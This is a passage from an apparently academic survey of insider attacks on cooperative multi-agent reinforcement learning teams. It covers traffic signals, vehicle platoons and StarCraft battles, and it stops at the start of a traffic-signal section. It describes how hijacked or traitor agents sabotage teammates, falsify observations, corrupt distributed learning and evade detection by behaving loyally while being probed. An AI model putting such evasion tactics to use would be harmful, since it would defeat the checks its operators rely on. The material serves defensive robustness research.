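Deliberate tests can also supply the missing information. If an engineer made the second signal commit one act of sabotage while the cars were heading north, the result would show which world the team was in. A real network has far more combinations of traffic and sabotage to try, but the example is still a reason to test a team against bad behaviour before relying on months of good results.

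### How fast a team could learn

Sun and Wang also give a learning algorithm with a limit on its expected security regret. Before each episode, the algorithm predicts the outcome of every policy and keeps the candidate models that fit the past data well enough. It then assigns each policy a probability, aiming to earn a good return while limiting how much better another policy could be under a model the data have not ruled out. The team draws one policy, runs it and updates the predictions with what it observes.

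Leaving out constants and logarithms, the limit is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{security regret}] \;\lesssim\; H^2 S\sqrt{AK} \;+\; \mathbb{E}[D_K],$$

where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ is the number of joint actions and $D_K$ is the response gap added up over all $K$ episodes. The first term is the cost of learning. It grows with the square root of $K$, so four times as many episodes only double it, and the average cost per episode halves. The second term is the part that good records cannot reveal. If the insider always comes within 0.1 points of the worst it could do, this term adds at most 0.1 per episode.

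The square root improves on earlier work. According to Sun and Wang, the result by Tian and colleagues for opponents whose actions are hidden grows with $K^{2/3}$. Over a million episodes, that factor is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for the square root.

The limit's growth rate is more encouraging than its size. Each step earns between 0 and 1, so security regret cannot exceed $HK$ under any policy, and a limit is useful only if it is lower than that. For a tiny version of the main road, with 10 states, 10 steps per episode and five signals with two options each (32 joint actions), the limit with Sun and Wang's constants drops below $HK$ only after more than 700 billion episodes. Constants in such proofs are often far larger than necessary, and the algorithm might learn much faster in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

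The figures are worse for realistic teams. Twenty signals with two options each have over a million joint actions. If each of five junctions records one queue that can have ten possible lengths, there are 100,000 states. The algorithm also needs a subroutine that finds nearly the best probabilities over all policies before every episode, and Sun and Wang do not show that a computer could do this in a reasonable time.

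The guarantee also assumes that the planner sees the whole state, whereas members under decentralised execution see only their own surroundings. It further assumes that the group of insiders stays the same throughout. If an attacker hijacked one controller this week and a different one next week, the learning problem would change and the guarantee would no longer apply.

### Whether the insider sees the plan

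The insider in these results sees the team's plan before choosing its own action. Sun and Wang also analyse a blind insider, which chooses at the same time as the team. It may know the team's policy, including the probability of each plan, but not which plan the team has drawn.

A one-step game shows the difference. An honest traffic signal chooses one of two routes for the cars, and the insider blocks one of the two. The team earns a reward of 1 if the cars get through.

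| Route chosen | Insider blocks north | Insider blocks south |
|---|---|---|
| North | 0 | 1 |
| South | 1 | 0 |

If the signal always chooses north, the team guarantees 0, because an insider that knows the policy will block north. If a fair coin determines the signal, a blind insider will block the wrong route half the time, whichever route it picks, so the team guarantees 1/2. An informed insider sees the result of the toss and blocks the chosen route, so the team still guarantees 0.

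In general, if the team uses plan $a$ with probability $\pi(a)$ and earns $r(a,u)$ when the insider does $u$, the guarantees in a one-step game are

$$\text{informed: } \sum_a \pi(a)\,\min_u r(a,u), \qquad\qquad \text{blind: } \min_u \sum_a \pi(a)\, r(a,u).$$

An informed insider picks the most damaging response to each plan separately, so mixing plans gives the average of their separate guarantees, which cannot be higher than the guarantee of the best single plan. A blind insider must find one response that works against the whole mixture, and no such response exists in the route game.

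Keeping the current plan secret can therefore protect the team even after an attacker has stolen the policy. A stolen copy of a shared network reveals the probabilities but not the next random draw. This protection disappears if every member generates its random numbers from the same seed, because the insider can then compute the draw too. Honest members that must make the same random choice also need to agree on it without the insider listening, which is difficult when the insider is on the team's channel. A central planner could send each member only its own part of the plan, although an insider might still guess some of the rest from the part it receives.

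### An insider with a goal of its own

Planning for the worst makes sense when a team knows nothing about the insider, but an insider with a specific goal may be easier to predict. Xu and colleagues (2025) analyze such an insider in their example of the driver who causes a collision to claim on the insurance. The insider is the following vehicle, and a leading vehicle is trying to move into the lane in front of it.

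The state $x$ lists the gap between the vehicles and their two speeds. The official goal of both is to hold a gap of 73 metres, a figure taken from the UK Highway Code, and a preferred speed, without accelerating or braking harder than necessary. The follower actually chooses its acceleration $u_2$ to minimise

$$\int_0^\infty \Big[(x-x_a)^\top Q_a (x-x_a) + r\,u_2^2 + \rho\,(u_2-u_2^*)^2\Big]\,dt.$$

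The three terms penalize the insider for missing its private target $x_a$, for effort, and for departing from a loyal driver's acceleration $u_2^*$. The target is a gap of 0 metres, and the weights on the first two terms are $Q_a$ and $r$.

A simplified version, with one decision and no effort cost, shows how the penalty $\rho$ works. Suppose the follower would privately like to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, while a loyal driver would brake at 1. It minimises $(u-2)^2 + \rho(u+1)^2$, and the solution is

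$$u = \frac{2-\rho}{1+\rho}.$$

With no penalty, the insider accelerates at 2. It accelerates at 0.5 when $\rho = 1$ and brakes at 0.7 when $\rho = 9$, which looks almost loyal. The gap still closes a little more than it should, so a cautious insider still does damage, but slowly.

The full problem is linear-quadratic, meaning the controls change the state linearly and the costs are squares. Standard control theory then gives the follower's best response as a linear rule, $u_2 = -Kx - k$. The state contains a gap and two speeds, so the rule has three gains and a constant. The leader does not know the follower's target, weights or caution, but to defend itself it needs only these four unknown numbers.

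To estimate the four numbers, the leader first assumes that the follower is loyal. It predicts how the gap and speeds should change, compares the prediction with what happens, and keeps adjusting the numbers to reduce the error. It filters the measurements so that it doesn't have to measure the state's rate of change directly. The gap and speeds also have to keep varying, because once they settle, every new measurement repeats the last one and many different rules fit equally well. The leader therefore adds small, wave-like accelerations to its own driving and observes the response.

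With enough variation, the estimates converge exponentially to the true values. The leader keeps recalculating its best control as if the current estimates were correct. Xu and colleagues prove that this control approaches the one the leader would have used if it had known the follower's rule from the start.

The researchers tested the method in a simulated lane change. The manoeuvre succeeded with a loyal follower and ended in a sideswipe when the follower was an insider and the leader did not suspect it. When the leader estimated the follower's rule and responded, the estimation error fell to zero and the gap returned to 73 metres. The probing made the gap oscillate, but by far less than the safety distance. In a separate comparison, the leader began its defence after 0, 2 or 4 seconds, and the longer it waited, the longer it took to restore the gap. The researchers add that it may be safer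 to abandon the lane change if the follower becomes increasingly aggressive.

This is consistent with Sun and Wang's example, in which watching the insider reveals nothing about what it could do, because the two make different assumptions about behaviour. Here, a fixed linear rule governs everything the follower does, so its response at a gap of 60 metres helps to predict its response at 20. Sun and Wang's insider can behave one way for 1,000 episodes and another way in the next. The leader cannot confirm from past data alone that its follower obeys a fixed linear rule.

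The follower also chooses its rule assuming that the leader will keep driving cooperatively, and it does not change the rule when the leader starts to probe and defend itself. A more capable insider might recognise the probing and respond as a loyal driver would until the probing stopped. The leader also sees the full state and knows which vehicle to suspect. It learns the follower's rule but not its motive, because different combinations of target, weights and caution can produce the same behaviour.

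### An insider that changes its behaviour

In the 2026 follow-up by Xu and colleagues, the follower switches between cooperative and hostile modes at unknown times, so the leader can no longer rely on a single fixed rule.

The leader now improves its own control rule without first estimating the follower's. For a short period it drives with some added random-looking variation and records what happens, then uses that batch of data repeatedly to update its rule. This is called off-policy learning because the data come from a different policy than the one being improved. The leader then uses the new rule for a fixed time and starts again with fresh data, whether or not it has noticed a change.

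How often it must relearn depends on how quickly the follower can switch. In the main theorem, the time between learning periods, $\Delta T$, must satisfy

$$\Delta T < \omega_{\min} - \frac{\ln(2\nu)}{\gamma_{\min}} - 2\zeta_{\max}.$$

Here $\omega_{\min}$ is the shortest time the follower spends in one mode, and $\zeta_{\max}$ is the longest time needed to collect a batch of data. The logarithmic term allows time for the vehicles to settle under the new control. In that term, $\gamma_{\min}$ is the slowest rate at which errors die out, and $\nu$ measures how much the modes differ. The condition allows time for two batches because a switch may occur in the middle of one. That batch would mix data from two modes, so the leader would need another from the new mode alone.

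The simulation used one cooperative mode and two hostile ones, and each lasted at least 24 seconds. The leader relearned every 8 or 10 seconds. Mixed batches produced larger swings in the gap, but the next clean batch corrected them and the leader kept a safe distance. In a separate run with a single hostile mode, the learned control also kept the vehicles safely apart. The ordinary cooperative control let the gap shrink, in extreme cases to zero.

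The guarantee has limits that an insider could exploit. It doesn't cover a follower that switches faster than the assumed minimum interval, and a follower that learned the leader's timetable could switch just after each batch. The modes must also be similar enough that the control learned for one keeps the vehicles stable at the start of the next. While switching continues, the theorem guarantees only that the vehicles stay within some distance of their target state, and that distance grows with the difference between the modes. They settle exactly on the target only if the switching stops.

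Both papers study a team of two, and Xu and colleagues leave larger teams to future work. In a larger team, the leader would first have to find out which member's rule it needed to learn.

### Liars in a network of learners

An insider can also do damage during training by corrupting what the other agents learn. In some teams that train without a central computer, each agent sees the state and the joint action but only its own cost, and the goal is to minimise the average cost across all agents. No agent can calculate that average alone, so each exchanges estimates with its neighbours in a communication network.

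In an existing algorithm called QD-learning, agent $i$ keeps an estimate $Q_i$ of the long-run average cost of each action in each state. After an action with private cost $c_i$, it updates the relevant estimate as follows:

$$Q_i \leftarrow Q_i - \beta\sum_{j}(Q_i - Q_j) + \alpha\Big(c_i + \gamma\min_{v} Q_i(x',v) - Q_i\Big).$$

The sum runs over the agent's neighbours, so the $\beta$ term pulls its estimate towards theirs. The $\alpha$ term pulls the estimate towards the agent's own experience, which is the sum of the cost it has just incurred and the discounted cost it expects from the next state $x'$. Both weights shrink over time, but $\beta$ shrinks more slowly, so agreement with the neighbours eventually outweighs the agent's own experience. If every agent is honest, all the estimates converge to the correct values.

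A single liar can exploit that pull towards agreement. Suppose five agents can all talk to one another. Four honest agents start with an estimate of 10, and the fifth reports 50 in every round. If we ignore the honest agents' own experience and fix $\beta$ at 0.1, their estimates rise to 14 after one round, 17.6 after two and about 45 after twenty. Because the liar never changes its report, the five agents can only agree on 50.

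The usual defence is for each agent to discard the highest and lowest values it receives. This limits how far a liar can pull the others, but it also discards honest information. Suppose five agents report costs of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 20. Dropping the two extremes leaves an average of 4. If the agent reporting 20 is lying, the honest average is 3.5. If it is honest, the true average is 6.8. Because the costs are private, the agents cannot tell from the reports which average is correct. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026) cites a proof that the honest agents' average generally cannot be computed exactly when some agents are Byzantine.

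Discarding extremes also requires a well-connected network. Many of these methods require it to be $(2F+1)$-robust, where $F$ is the number of lying neighbours each agent must be able to withstand. In an $r$-robust network, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with $r$ or more neighbours outside that group. With $r = 2F+1$, that agent can discard $F$ high values and $F$ low ones and still use at least one outsider's value, so no two groups can settle on different answers by ignoring everyone else.

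With one liar, the network must be 3-robust. Five agents that can all talk to one another just meet this requirement. Five signals in a row that talk only to adjacent signals do not, because only one link connects the first two signals to the last three. Lee and Panagou also point out that checking robustness is coNP-complete, so no known method does it quickly for every large network.

### Exact learning when only the links are attacked

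Lee and Panagou's algorithm from April 2026 converges to the optimal values, but against a more limited attacker. Every agent is honest, and the attacker can alter or block messages on at most $F$ links per communication round.

The agents communicate in two rounds. First, each sends its estimate, labelled with its own number, to its neighbours. Then each passes on what it has received, so that an agent gets several copies of the same estimate by different routes. It accepts an estimate only if at least $3F+1$ copies match.

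The threshold follows from counting the false copies. An attack on one link can mislead the agents at both ends, so the first round can create at most $2F$ false copies of a given estimate. The second round can corrupt at most $F$ more copies on their way to the receiver. With one attacked link per round, at most three copies can be false, so four matching copies must be genuine.

Discarding extreme values can leave agent A using agent B's values while B discards A's, which biases the final average. The new filter keeps the exchange two-way. The agents are then effectively running the original QD-learning over a different network, so the original proof that they reach the correct values still applies. In Lee and Panagou's simulations, their algorithm converged to the optimal solution under link attacks, while earlier methods did not.

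This method needs a dense network and more messages. An attacker that can plant three false copies can also spoil three true ones, so an agent is sure to accept a true estimate if it has seven routes to the source. Eight agents that can all talk to one another have seven routes between each pair. The signals in a row have at most one, so they would never accept anything. The second round can also require as many messages as the square of the number of neighbours. However, the network condition that Lee and Panagou introduce can be checked in polynomial time, unlike $(2F+1)$-robustness.

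A table with an entry for every state and action soon becomes too large. The successor paper, *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Panagou, September 2026), uses actor-critic learning instead. Each agent adjusts a policy (the actor) using an estimate of future reward (the critic). The critic is a weighted sum of chosen features of the state, so the agents share a limited set of weights rather than a whole table. The attacker is slightly more restricted than before and can corrupt at most $F$ links across both rounds combined.

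On a suitable network, the agents' weights and policies converge to the same limits as they would without an attack. This guarantee is weaker than convergence to the best policy, because training that would have reached a mediocre policy without an attack still will. Lee and Panagou also demonstrate the method on robots learning to hold a formation, using nonlinear approximations that the theorem does not cover.

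The word "fully" in both titles applies only to attacks on communication. If the agents are honest and can hold secret keys, signed messages are a simpler way to detect alterations, though they cannot recover a message that the attacker has blocked. Neither signing messages nor comparing copies would stop an agent from lying about its own costs, because it can sign the same false number and send it to every neighbour.

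## Experiments in games

Unlike a proof, a game experiment shows only the harm from an attack that somebody has found, so a team that survives that attack may still lose to a better attacker. But experiments let researchers test teams of neural networks whose worst case nobody could calculate. Most use SMAC, and they show clearly that one member can make its team lose a battle. They show less clearly how much of the damage comes from losing that member's work and how much from the honest members' response.

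### False observations for one unit

Lin and colleagues described their 2020 experiment as the first study of cooperative learned teams under attack, although Klima and colleagues had trained pairs of controllers against attacks two years earlier. Their team of two Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, and three Zealots, which fight at close range, faced an identical enemy force. The team had learned with QMIX, an algorithm in which each unit's network estimates the value of each action the unit can take. During training, another network combines the values of the chosen actions into an estimate of the team's total reward.

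The attacker altered the observations of only one of the team's five units, a Stalker. The team's win rate fell from 98.9% to 0%, and its average reward from 20 to 9.4.

The attacker first works out which actions by the Stalker would hurt the team most. Lin and colleagues trained a network to find these actions while the other four units kept their policies unchanged. At each step of the battle, the attacker alters the Stalker's observation until the Stalker's own network picks the harmful action.

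The second part was difficult because the observation has only 96 numbers, and changing one of them often moves the values of all the actions in the same direction. For example, if the unit's own health appears lower, every action may look worse. The researchers therefore changed two numbers at a time, looking for pairs that raised the value of the target action and lowered the others, and tried larger changes only when small ones failed. The changes added up to 8.3 on average, where each number runs from −1 to 1. A simpler standard method left the team winning 28.7% of its battles.

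In this battle, giving the Stalker false observations cut the team's reward by 10.62 points, almost as much as the 10.65-point cut when the attacker controlled the unit's actions directly.

The attacker needed a good deal of access. To learn the harmful policy, it had to play practice games against the trained team, though it did not need to know anything about the team's networks. To falsify the observations, it needed the victim's network weights and the ability to rewrite the victim's inputs at every step. Lin and colleagues suggest that an attacker without the weights could train a copy of the network and attack the copy, but they did not test this.

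### What a learned harmful policy adds

Before falsifying any observations, the researchers controlled the Stalker directly and compared several ways of choosing its actions, with 500 games for each.

| How the Stalker chose its actions | Average team reward | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Its trained policy | 20.00 | 99.8% |
| At random | 11.10 | 3.4% |
| Lowest estimated value for the team | 10.58 | 1.4% |
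| Lowest value according to its own network | 10.52 | 1.0% |
| Learned harmful policy | 9.39 | 0% |

(The normal win rate here is slightly higher than the 98.9% that Lin and colleagues give for their main result.)

The learned policy did the most damage because it plans over the whole battle. A low value in QMIX marks an action that looks bad assuming every unit returns to its best play at the next step. An attacker that always picks the lowest-value action therefore makes a series of separate bad moves. With this attack, the Stalker walked out of the enemy's sight, stayed hidden and was still alive when its team lost. Under the learned policy, it also hid at first, but came out when its team was nearly beaten and got itself killed. It sometimes lured teammates along.

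Random actions alone, however, produced about five-sixths of the loss in reward, and the team then won only 3.4% of its games. Most of the damage in this battle did not require a clever attacker. A five-against-five fight is evenly matched, so a team that loses the use of one unit may well be beaten whatever that unit does. Lin and colleagues report no games in which the Stalker was missing, so nobody can tell how much harm it did beyond not fighting. The swarm researchers did make this kind of comparison, testing 24 healthy robots and then a group of 25 that included a faulty one.

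The learned policy was also the better choice only if the attacker could make the Stalker follow it. When the researchers allowed only a small fixed change to the observation at each attempt, the team won 83% of its games if the attacker aimed for the learned policy's actions, but 2% if it aimed for the actions that the Stalker's own network valued least. Some of the learned policy's actions were too far from what the network preferred in that situation. The researchers then trained a version that was penalized for choosing such actions, and this version, with flexible changes to the observation, produced the result of 10.62 points.

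### An insider that draws the others out of position

A hijacked team member can do damage without altering anyone else's observations, because its teammates can see and react to it. *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) trains an insider to exploit those reactions using only actions that the game permits. The attacker does not choose which unit to control and does not know the other units' network weights or rewards. It sees the full state of the game during training, but only its own unit's observations during the attack.

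An ordinary adversarial policy learns from the harm it causes. In StarCraft, its reward $r^\alpha_t$ rises with allied losses and falls with enemy losses. Li and colleagues add a second reward for influencing teammates:

$$r_t = r^\alpha_t + \lambda I_t, \qquad I_t = -\sum_i \lVert \hat p_i - e_i \rVert_1.$$

Here $\hat p_i$ gives the predicted probabilities of honest unit $i$'s next action, and $e_i$ puts all the probability on a harmful target action. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much influence counts. One extra network makes the predictions from the honest units' observed behavior. Another, called the targeted adversarial oracle, learns by trial and error which combination of target actions would harm the team most.

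Suppose an honest marine will shoot enemy A with probability 0.7, shoot enemy B with probability 0.2 and move north with probability 0.1, and the target is for it to move north. The distance is 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.8. If the insider's behaviour changes these probabilities to 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, the distance falls to 0.8. With $\lambda = 0.1$, this change adds 0.1 to the insider's reward, even before it causes any deaths.

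Mutual information, an older and simpler measure of influence, measures how well one agent's action predicts another's. But an insider can raise that score by adapting its own actions to its teammates, without disturbing them. Li and colleagues found that rewarding mutual information often made the attack less effective than using no influence reward, and more so as the reward's weight increased.

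They compared their insider with four earlier attacks in six SMAC battles and six tasks where agents controlled different joints of a simulated robot that was supposed to move quickly in one direction. The new attack scored higher in 10 of the 12. The score is the attacker's reward, so it does not show how often the honest team lost. The researchers also tried the attack on physical robots.

Replays of a battle between 10 marines and 11 enemies show more clearly why a team fails. The insider lured some of the honest marines north while others went straight east towards the enemy. The first to arrive fought alone and died, and the enemy then turned on the rest. The survivors also spread their fire over many enemies instead of killing them one at a time.

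A rough model shows why late arrival is so costly. If each unit destroys opponents at the same steady rate, the difference between the squares of the two sides' numbers stays constant during a fight. Nine marines who attack 11 enemies together lose, but leave about $\sqrt{11^2-9^2} \approx 6.3$ of them. If five marines arrive first and four later, the first group leaves about 9.8 enemies and the second leaves about 8.9. The same nine marines destroy about two enemies instead of nearly five. (The trained team can beat a larger force because it uses better tactics than this model allows.)

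Scattered fire also makes the shots that hit less effective. Suppose three marines each do 1 point of damage per step, and three enemies each have 6 points of health and fire once per step. If the marines concentrate on one enemy at a time, they kill one every two steps, and the enemies fire 6 + 4 + 2 = 12 shots before the last one dies. If each marine shoots a different enemy, the marines do the same 18 points of damage in total, but all three enemies survive for six steps and fire 18 shots.

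Each honest marine in these battles was still applying its trained policy to what it observed, but one teammate was behaving in a way that no teammate had in training. This is the reliance problem from the lifting example, except that here the honest members make the serious mistakes. The evidence for the exact mechanism is weaker than the evidence that the attack works, because it comes from replays of one map. The mechanism does fit the oracle's targets, which sent two of the marines north and later assigned three marines different enemies to shoot.

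### Traitors that seek unfamiliar situations

If honest members fail because they meet situations they never saw in training, an attacker can deliberately search for such situations. *CuDA2* (2024) trains traitor agents to do this against a team whose policy is already fixed. It first trains a novelty detector alongside the team's policy, using random network distillation, in which one network learns to copy the outputs of another network with fixed random weights. Its error is small in familiar states and large in unfamiliar ones, so the error indicates how unusual a state is.

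The traitors learn to minimise the team's reward, with an extra reward that depends on how novelty changes from one state to the next. Rewarding novelty itself would be risky for the attacker, because a traitor might wander through strange states that do the team no harm. *CuDA2* therefore uses potential-based reward shaping. In its standard form, if $\Phi(s)$ is the score of state $s$, the extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

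$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a whole game, the discounted extra rewards cancel except for a term at the start and one at the end. A traitor therefore cannot gain by revisiting the same states, and the policy that does the team the most harm remains the best one. The extra reward only helps the traitor find that policy sooner.

This suggests that testers may find some of a team's weaknesses much faster by searching for unfamiliar states than by searching only for low reward.

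### Training a team to suspect its members

The most direct defence is to include insiders in training. But honest members who prepare for the worst from everyone may cooperate too little when there is no insider. In their 2023 work on Byzantine robustness, Li and colleagues instead train each member to estimate who the insider is and act on that estimate.

At the start of each training game, all members are honest with probability one-half. Otherwise, one member chosen at random is the insider for the whole game, so in a team of four, each member is the insider in 12.5% of games. Each honest member has a belief network that uses its past observations to estimate the probability that each teammate is an insider. Training corrects these estimates using each teammate's true role, but deployed members have only the estimates. The insider learns to do as much harm as it can, and it updates more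 often than the team so that the honest members always face a strong attacker.

If $\theta$ records who is the insider and $V_\theta$ is the team's expected return in that case, the older approach and the new one aim for

$$\text{older: } \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)}\Big[\min_{\hat\pi} V_\theta\Big], \qquad\qquad \text{new: } \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta \mid H)}\Big[\min_{\hat\pi} V_\theta\Big].$$

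Both approaches assume that an insider will use its most harmful policy $\hat\pi$. The older approach weighs the cases by how common they are, and the new one by how likely they are given the history $H$ that a team member has seen. Suppose an insider leaves the battle at a given moment 60% of the time, and an honest marine 5% of the time. If a teammate leaves once, the probability that it is the insider rises from 12.5% to 63%. After a second departure, if the two are independent, it rises to 95%.

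The simplest of the three games in the study shows how much this knowledge helps an insider. Two agents play 100 rounds and succeed by choosing the same action in one state and different actions in another. Two honest agents can succeed every time by following a pattern, but an insider that knows the pattern can make every round fail. Because both agents choose at the same time, the honest agent can protect itself by choosing randomly, as in the route game. With one point per success, the best score under attack is 50.

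In training, the honest agent's partner is the insider in one game out of three. An agent that never tells the two cases apart does best by always following the pattern, which earns 100 with an honest partner and 0 with an insider, or about 67 on average. An agent that knew which partner it had would earn 100 with an honest partner and 50 with an insider, or about 83 on average.

The trained team came close to the best possible score under attack in this game and in the two larger ones, a food-gathering game and a SMAC battle. It did about as well as a version that was given the insider's true identity. The researchers tested the finished team by training a new attacker against it, and repeated this for every team member and five random seeds. They also tried random actions, noisy observations and attackers trained against other teams. Averaged over all these disturbances, the team's reward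 was 25% higher than that of the alternatives in SMAC and about 6% higher in each of the other games.

The SMAC battle also provides a rough version of the comparison missing from Lin and colleagues' experiment. It pits four marines against three, so if the insider merely stayed out of the way, the three honest marines would face three enemies on equal terms. Any further damage has to come through the honest marines' responses, because the game does not let units attack their allies. With two older training methods, an insider moving downwards drew two honest marines away and left the third to fight all three enemies. Training for robustness without beliefs helped, but an advancing insider could still trigger a mistake. Two half-healthy marines fell back as if the insider had come to relieve them, exposing a weaker teammate, who died at once. The team with beliefs kept its fire concentrated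 and moved healthy marines in front of damaged ones.

With no insider present, the team performed about as well as MAPPO, a standard algorithm that ignores insiders. This result calls for some caution because the researchers saved the version of each robust team that gained robustness without losing cooperative reward. Such a version could exist even if the method usually lowered that reward. In the two-agent game, the insider's training could become unstable, and the learning rates needed extensive tuning.

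The method is proven to outperform the older approach only as time goes to infinity, when the belief has settled on the truth. Battles are short, and an insider that fights loyally until the decisive moment gives its teammates little evidence against it. Li and colleagues also assume one insider per game and leave cases with several insiders, or one that attacks only occasionally, to later work. They did not test the method against their own influence attack, so it is still unknown whether suspicion protects a team from an insider that uses this attack to draw it out of position.

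### Training against a population of attackers

A team that trains against a single attacker may learn to beat only that attacker. Researchers have therefore trained teams against several at once. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared seven training methods in six SMAC battles, including three that show how this idea developed:

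- **RARL** trains the team against one attacker that keeps adapting to it.
- **RAP** draws an attacker at random from a population.
- **ROMANCE**, which Yuan and colleagues published in 2023, makes the population evolve.

ROMANCE scores each attacker on how much it reduces the team's return and how much its behaviour differs from that of the other attackers. Without the second criterion, the population could fill up with near-copies of one strong attacker. Each attacker forces a chosen unit to take the action to which the unit's own network assigns the lowest value, but only for a limited number of steps per game.

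Against this kind of attack, ROMANCE won 87.5% of its battles on average, while ordinary QMIX won 69.6%. Without an attack, ROMANCE won 97.0% and QMIX 98.7%, a gap within the variation between training runs. ROMANCE's two predecessors, RARL and RAP, won 92.5% and 94.7% without an attack. The largest drop from QMIX was in a battle between two mixed forces of nine units, where RARL won 84.0% without an attack and QMIX won 99.1%. RARL's standard deviation there was 33.7 points, so some of its training runs evidently went badly wrong.

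The attackers in ROMANCE's population vary, but they all strike one unit at a time, and their variety did not protect ROMANCE from a different kind of attack. When Lee and colleagues disrupted several units in a coordinated sequence, ROMANCE's average win rate fell to 59.1%.

### Attacking the units that come to help

In the Wolfpack attack, the attacker first makes one randomly chosen unit take the action that most lowers the team's estimated total value $Q^{tot}$. Over the next three steps, it does the same to the units most likely to help the first one, for example by healing or shielding it.

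The attacker calculates how much the first disruption would change every other unit's action values if the team learned from it, then picks the units with the largest changes as helpers. In an eight-marine battle and a ten-unit battle, this worked better than picking the nearest units, so the units that matter most to a teammate are not always the nearest ones.

Timing matters as well. A neural network predicts the total drop in value, $\hat\Delta_l$, from an attack that begins at step $l$. Looking ahead 20 steps, the attacker starts now, at step $t$, with probability

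$$P_t = \frac{\exp(\hat\Delta_t/T)}{\sum_{l=t}^{t+19}\exp(\hat\Delta_l/T)}.$$

The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the attacker favours the most damaging moments. If the team would lose 2 points of value from an attack now and 1 point from an attack at any of the other 19 steps, the probability of attacking now is 99.9% at $T=0.1$, 28% at $T=0.5$ and 5.5% at $T=10$. Lee and colleagues chose 0.5. Teams that trained against very predictable timing were weak against other attacks, and teams that trained against nearly random timing rarely practised the critical moments.

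Their defence, WALL, simply trains a team while the Wolfpack attack is going on. These are the average percentages of battles won over the six maps:

| Training method | No attack | Random actions | Evolved attackers | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX, no attacks | 98.7 | 78.6 | 69.6 | 39.4 |
| Random actions | 99.3 | 89.4 | 76.9 | 63.5 |
| RARL | 92.5 | 78.0 | 77.9 | 52.5 |
| RAP | 94.7 | 86.0 | 81.5 | 58.5 |
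| ERNIE (small changes to observations and actions) | 99.1 | 82.7 | 76.0 | 50.5 |
| ROMANCE | 97.0 | 87.8 | 87.5 | 59.1 |
| WALL | 99.4 | 95.9 | 93.6 | 93.4 |

WALL does not visibly reduce performance in battles without an attack, and it beats ROMANCE even against the evolved attackers that ROMANCE trained to resist. In one replayed battle, the attacker disrupted the same units at the same steps in two teams. The ordinary QMIX team lost every unit. In the WALL team, the other units moved in to protect the disrupted ones, and the team won.

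Training against random actions was surprisingly competitive, doing slightly better than ROMANCE against the Wolfpack attack, though five training runs per method are too few to make the difference decisive. A designer who does not know what attack to expect would get a good part of the benefit from random actions, which take no effort to design.

Teams trained with WALL still lost about 16% of the eight-marine battles under the Wolfpack attack and about 13% of the three-marine battles under both random actions and evolved attackers. Training can also be too hard. When the attacker disrupted four helpers instead of three in the eight-marine battle, the resulting team was weaker because it had too little chance to learn anything useful. Li and colleagues found the same limit with an older method in their belief study, where large disturbances stopped that method from learning to cooperate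 at all.

The Wolfpack attacker differs from a single insider. It can override the action of any unit, move from one unit to others within a few steps, and use an estimate of the team's value that an outsider would have to build. But it could disrupt at most four or eight steps of each battle, a limit that applied to every attack the researchers tested. Results on the map with two Stalkers and three Zealots, which Lin and colleagues also used, show how much this limit matters. A QMIX team there won 80.4% of its battles when random actions replaced trained ones for up to eight steps. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, a QMIX team won 3.4% when one Stalker acted at random throughout. The two teams came from separate training runs, but a gap that wide suggests that WALL's 93.4% should not be taken as evidence that a team can withstand a member that stays hostile for the whole battle.

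The attackers in this comparison also came from separate training runs, so each team faced attacks it had not seen, which guards against a team memorising its opponent. This is still an easier test than facing an attacker trained against the finished team to find its remaining weaknesses, as in Li and colleagues' belief study.

### What a battle score leaves out

Win rate counts each game only as won or lost, so it can fall much further than the team's performance. When Lin and colleagues' Stalker acted at random, the team's wins fell by 97% but its reward fell by 45%, and part of that 45% was the lost bonus for winning. Traffic delay has no threshold between winning and losing. One bad signal in a road network might do harm comparable to the drop in reward, but the near-total collapse in win rate has no obvious counterpart.

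The teams are also small. The battles in Lee and colleagues' comparison involve three to ten allied units, and the influence attack's best-documented battle involves ten. One marine can therefore make up a third of its team, a much larger share than one traffic signal in a city, which may be one of a thousand. Under the Wolfpack attack, QMIX won 31% of battles with three marines, 11% with eight marines and 59% with a mixed force of nine. These scores do not show whether larger teams cope better, because the number of helpers under attack grew with the team and the types of unit differed.

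Each battle is short and the next one starts with all units restored, so an insider has little time to do harm and no reason to stay hidden for later. A traffic controller, by contrast, runs for years. Honest controllers nearby would have more time to learn which one to suspect, but an insider could also wait until traffic is heavy, such as when a crowd leaves a stadium. Win rate also doesn't measure resilience, because no team has to repair the damage after the insider has gone.

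The rules also prevent the crudest kinds of sabotage. SMAC units cannot shoot their allies. In the food-gathering game, Li and colleagues switched off collisions because an insider could otherwise block its teammates and leave them stuck for the rest of the game. That makes sense for studying subtler influence, but a hijacked vehicle or a stalled robot can block others in this way. A marine's death also affects nothing beyond the score, so a policy that sacrifices one unit to win the battle counts as a success, while sacrificing a vehicle with passengers on board would be unacceptable.

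The games also have no human operators. Nobody watches the battle and removes the Stalker, whereas a traffic engineer could put a suspicious junction on a fixed timetable. To that extent, the games exaggerate the harm an insider would do, at least if its behaviour looks odd to a person.

Finally, the attackers can practise as often as they like in the same game that they will later attack. The influence attack needs no stolen network weights, but it needs thousands of practice battles with the trained team and a view of the full state during practice. An intruder in a road network would have to build a simulator of the roads and obtain or imitate the other signals' policies, then hope that the harmful behaviour still worked in real traffic. An attacker with time and a leaked copy of the control software would be much closer to the position of the attackers in the games. The defenders have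 the same advantage, since the teams that withstood attacks in these experiments had practised against insiders in the same game where the researchers tested them.

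## Simulated and laboratory tests of traffic signals

Road networks are closer than StarCraft to the settings where an insider could do real harm. The damage appears as minutes of waiting, and a jam at one junction can spread to the next. Most experiments run in a simulator, usually SUMO, which models each car individually, but several use street layouts and traffic data from real cities. The 2025 robustness study by Li, Mao and colleagues also includes traffic tasks. One recent project went further and used recordings from roadside detectors and a commercial signal controller.

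### How junctions become a team

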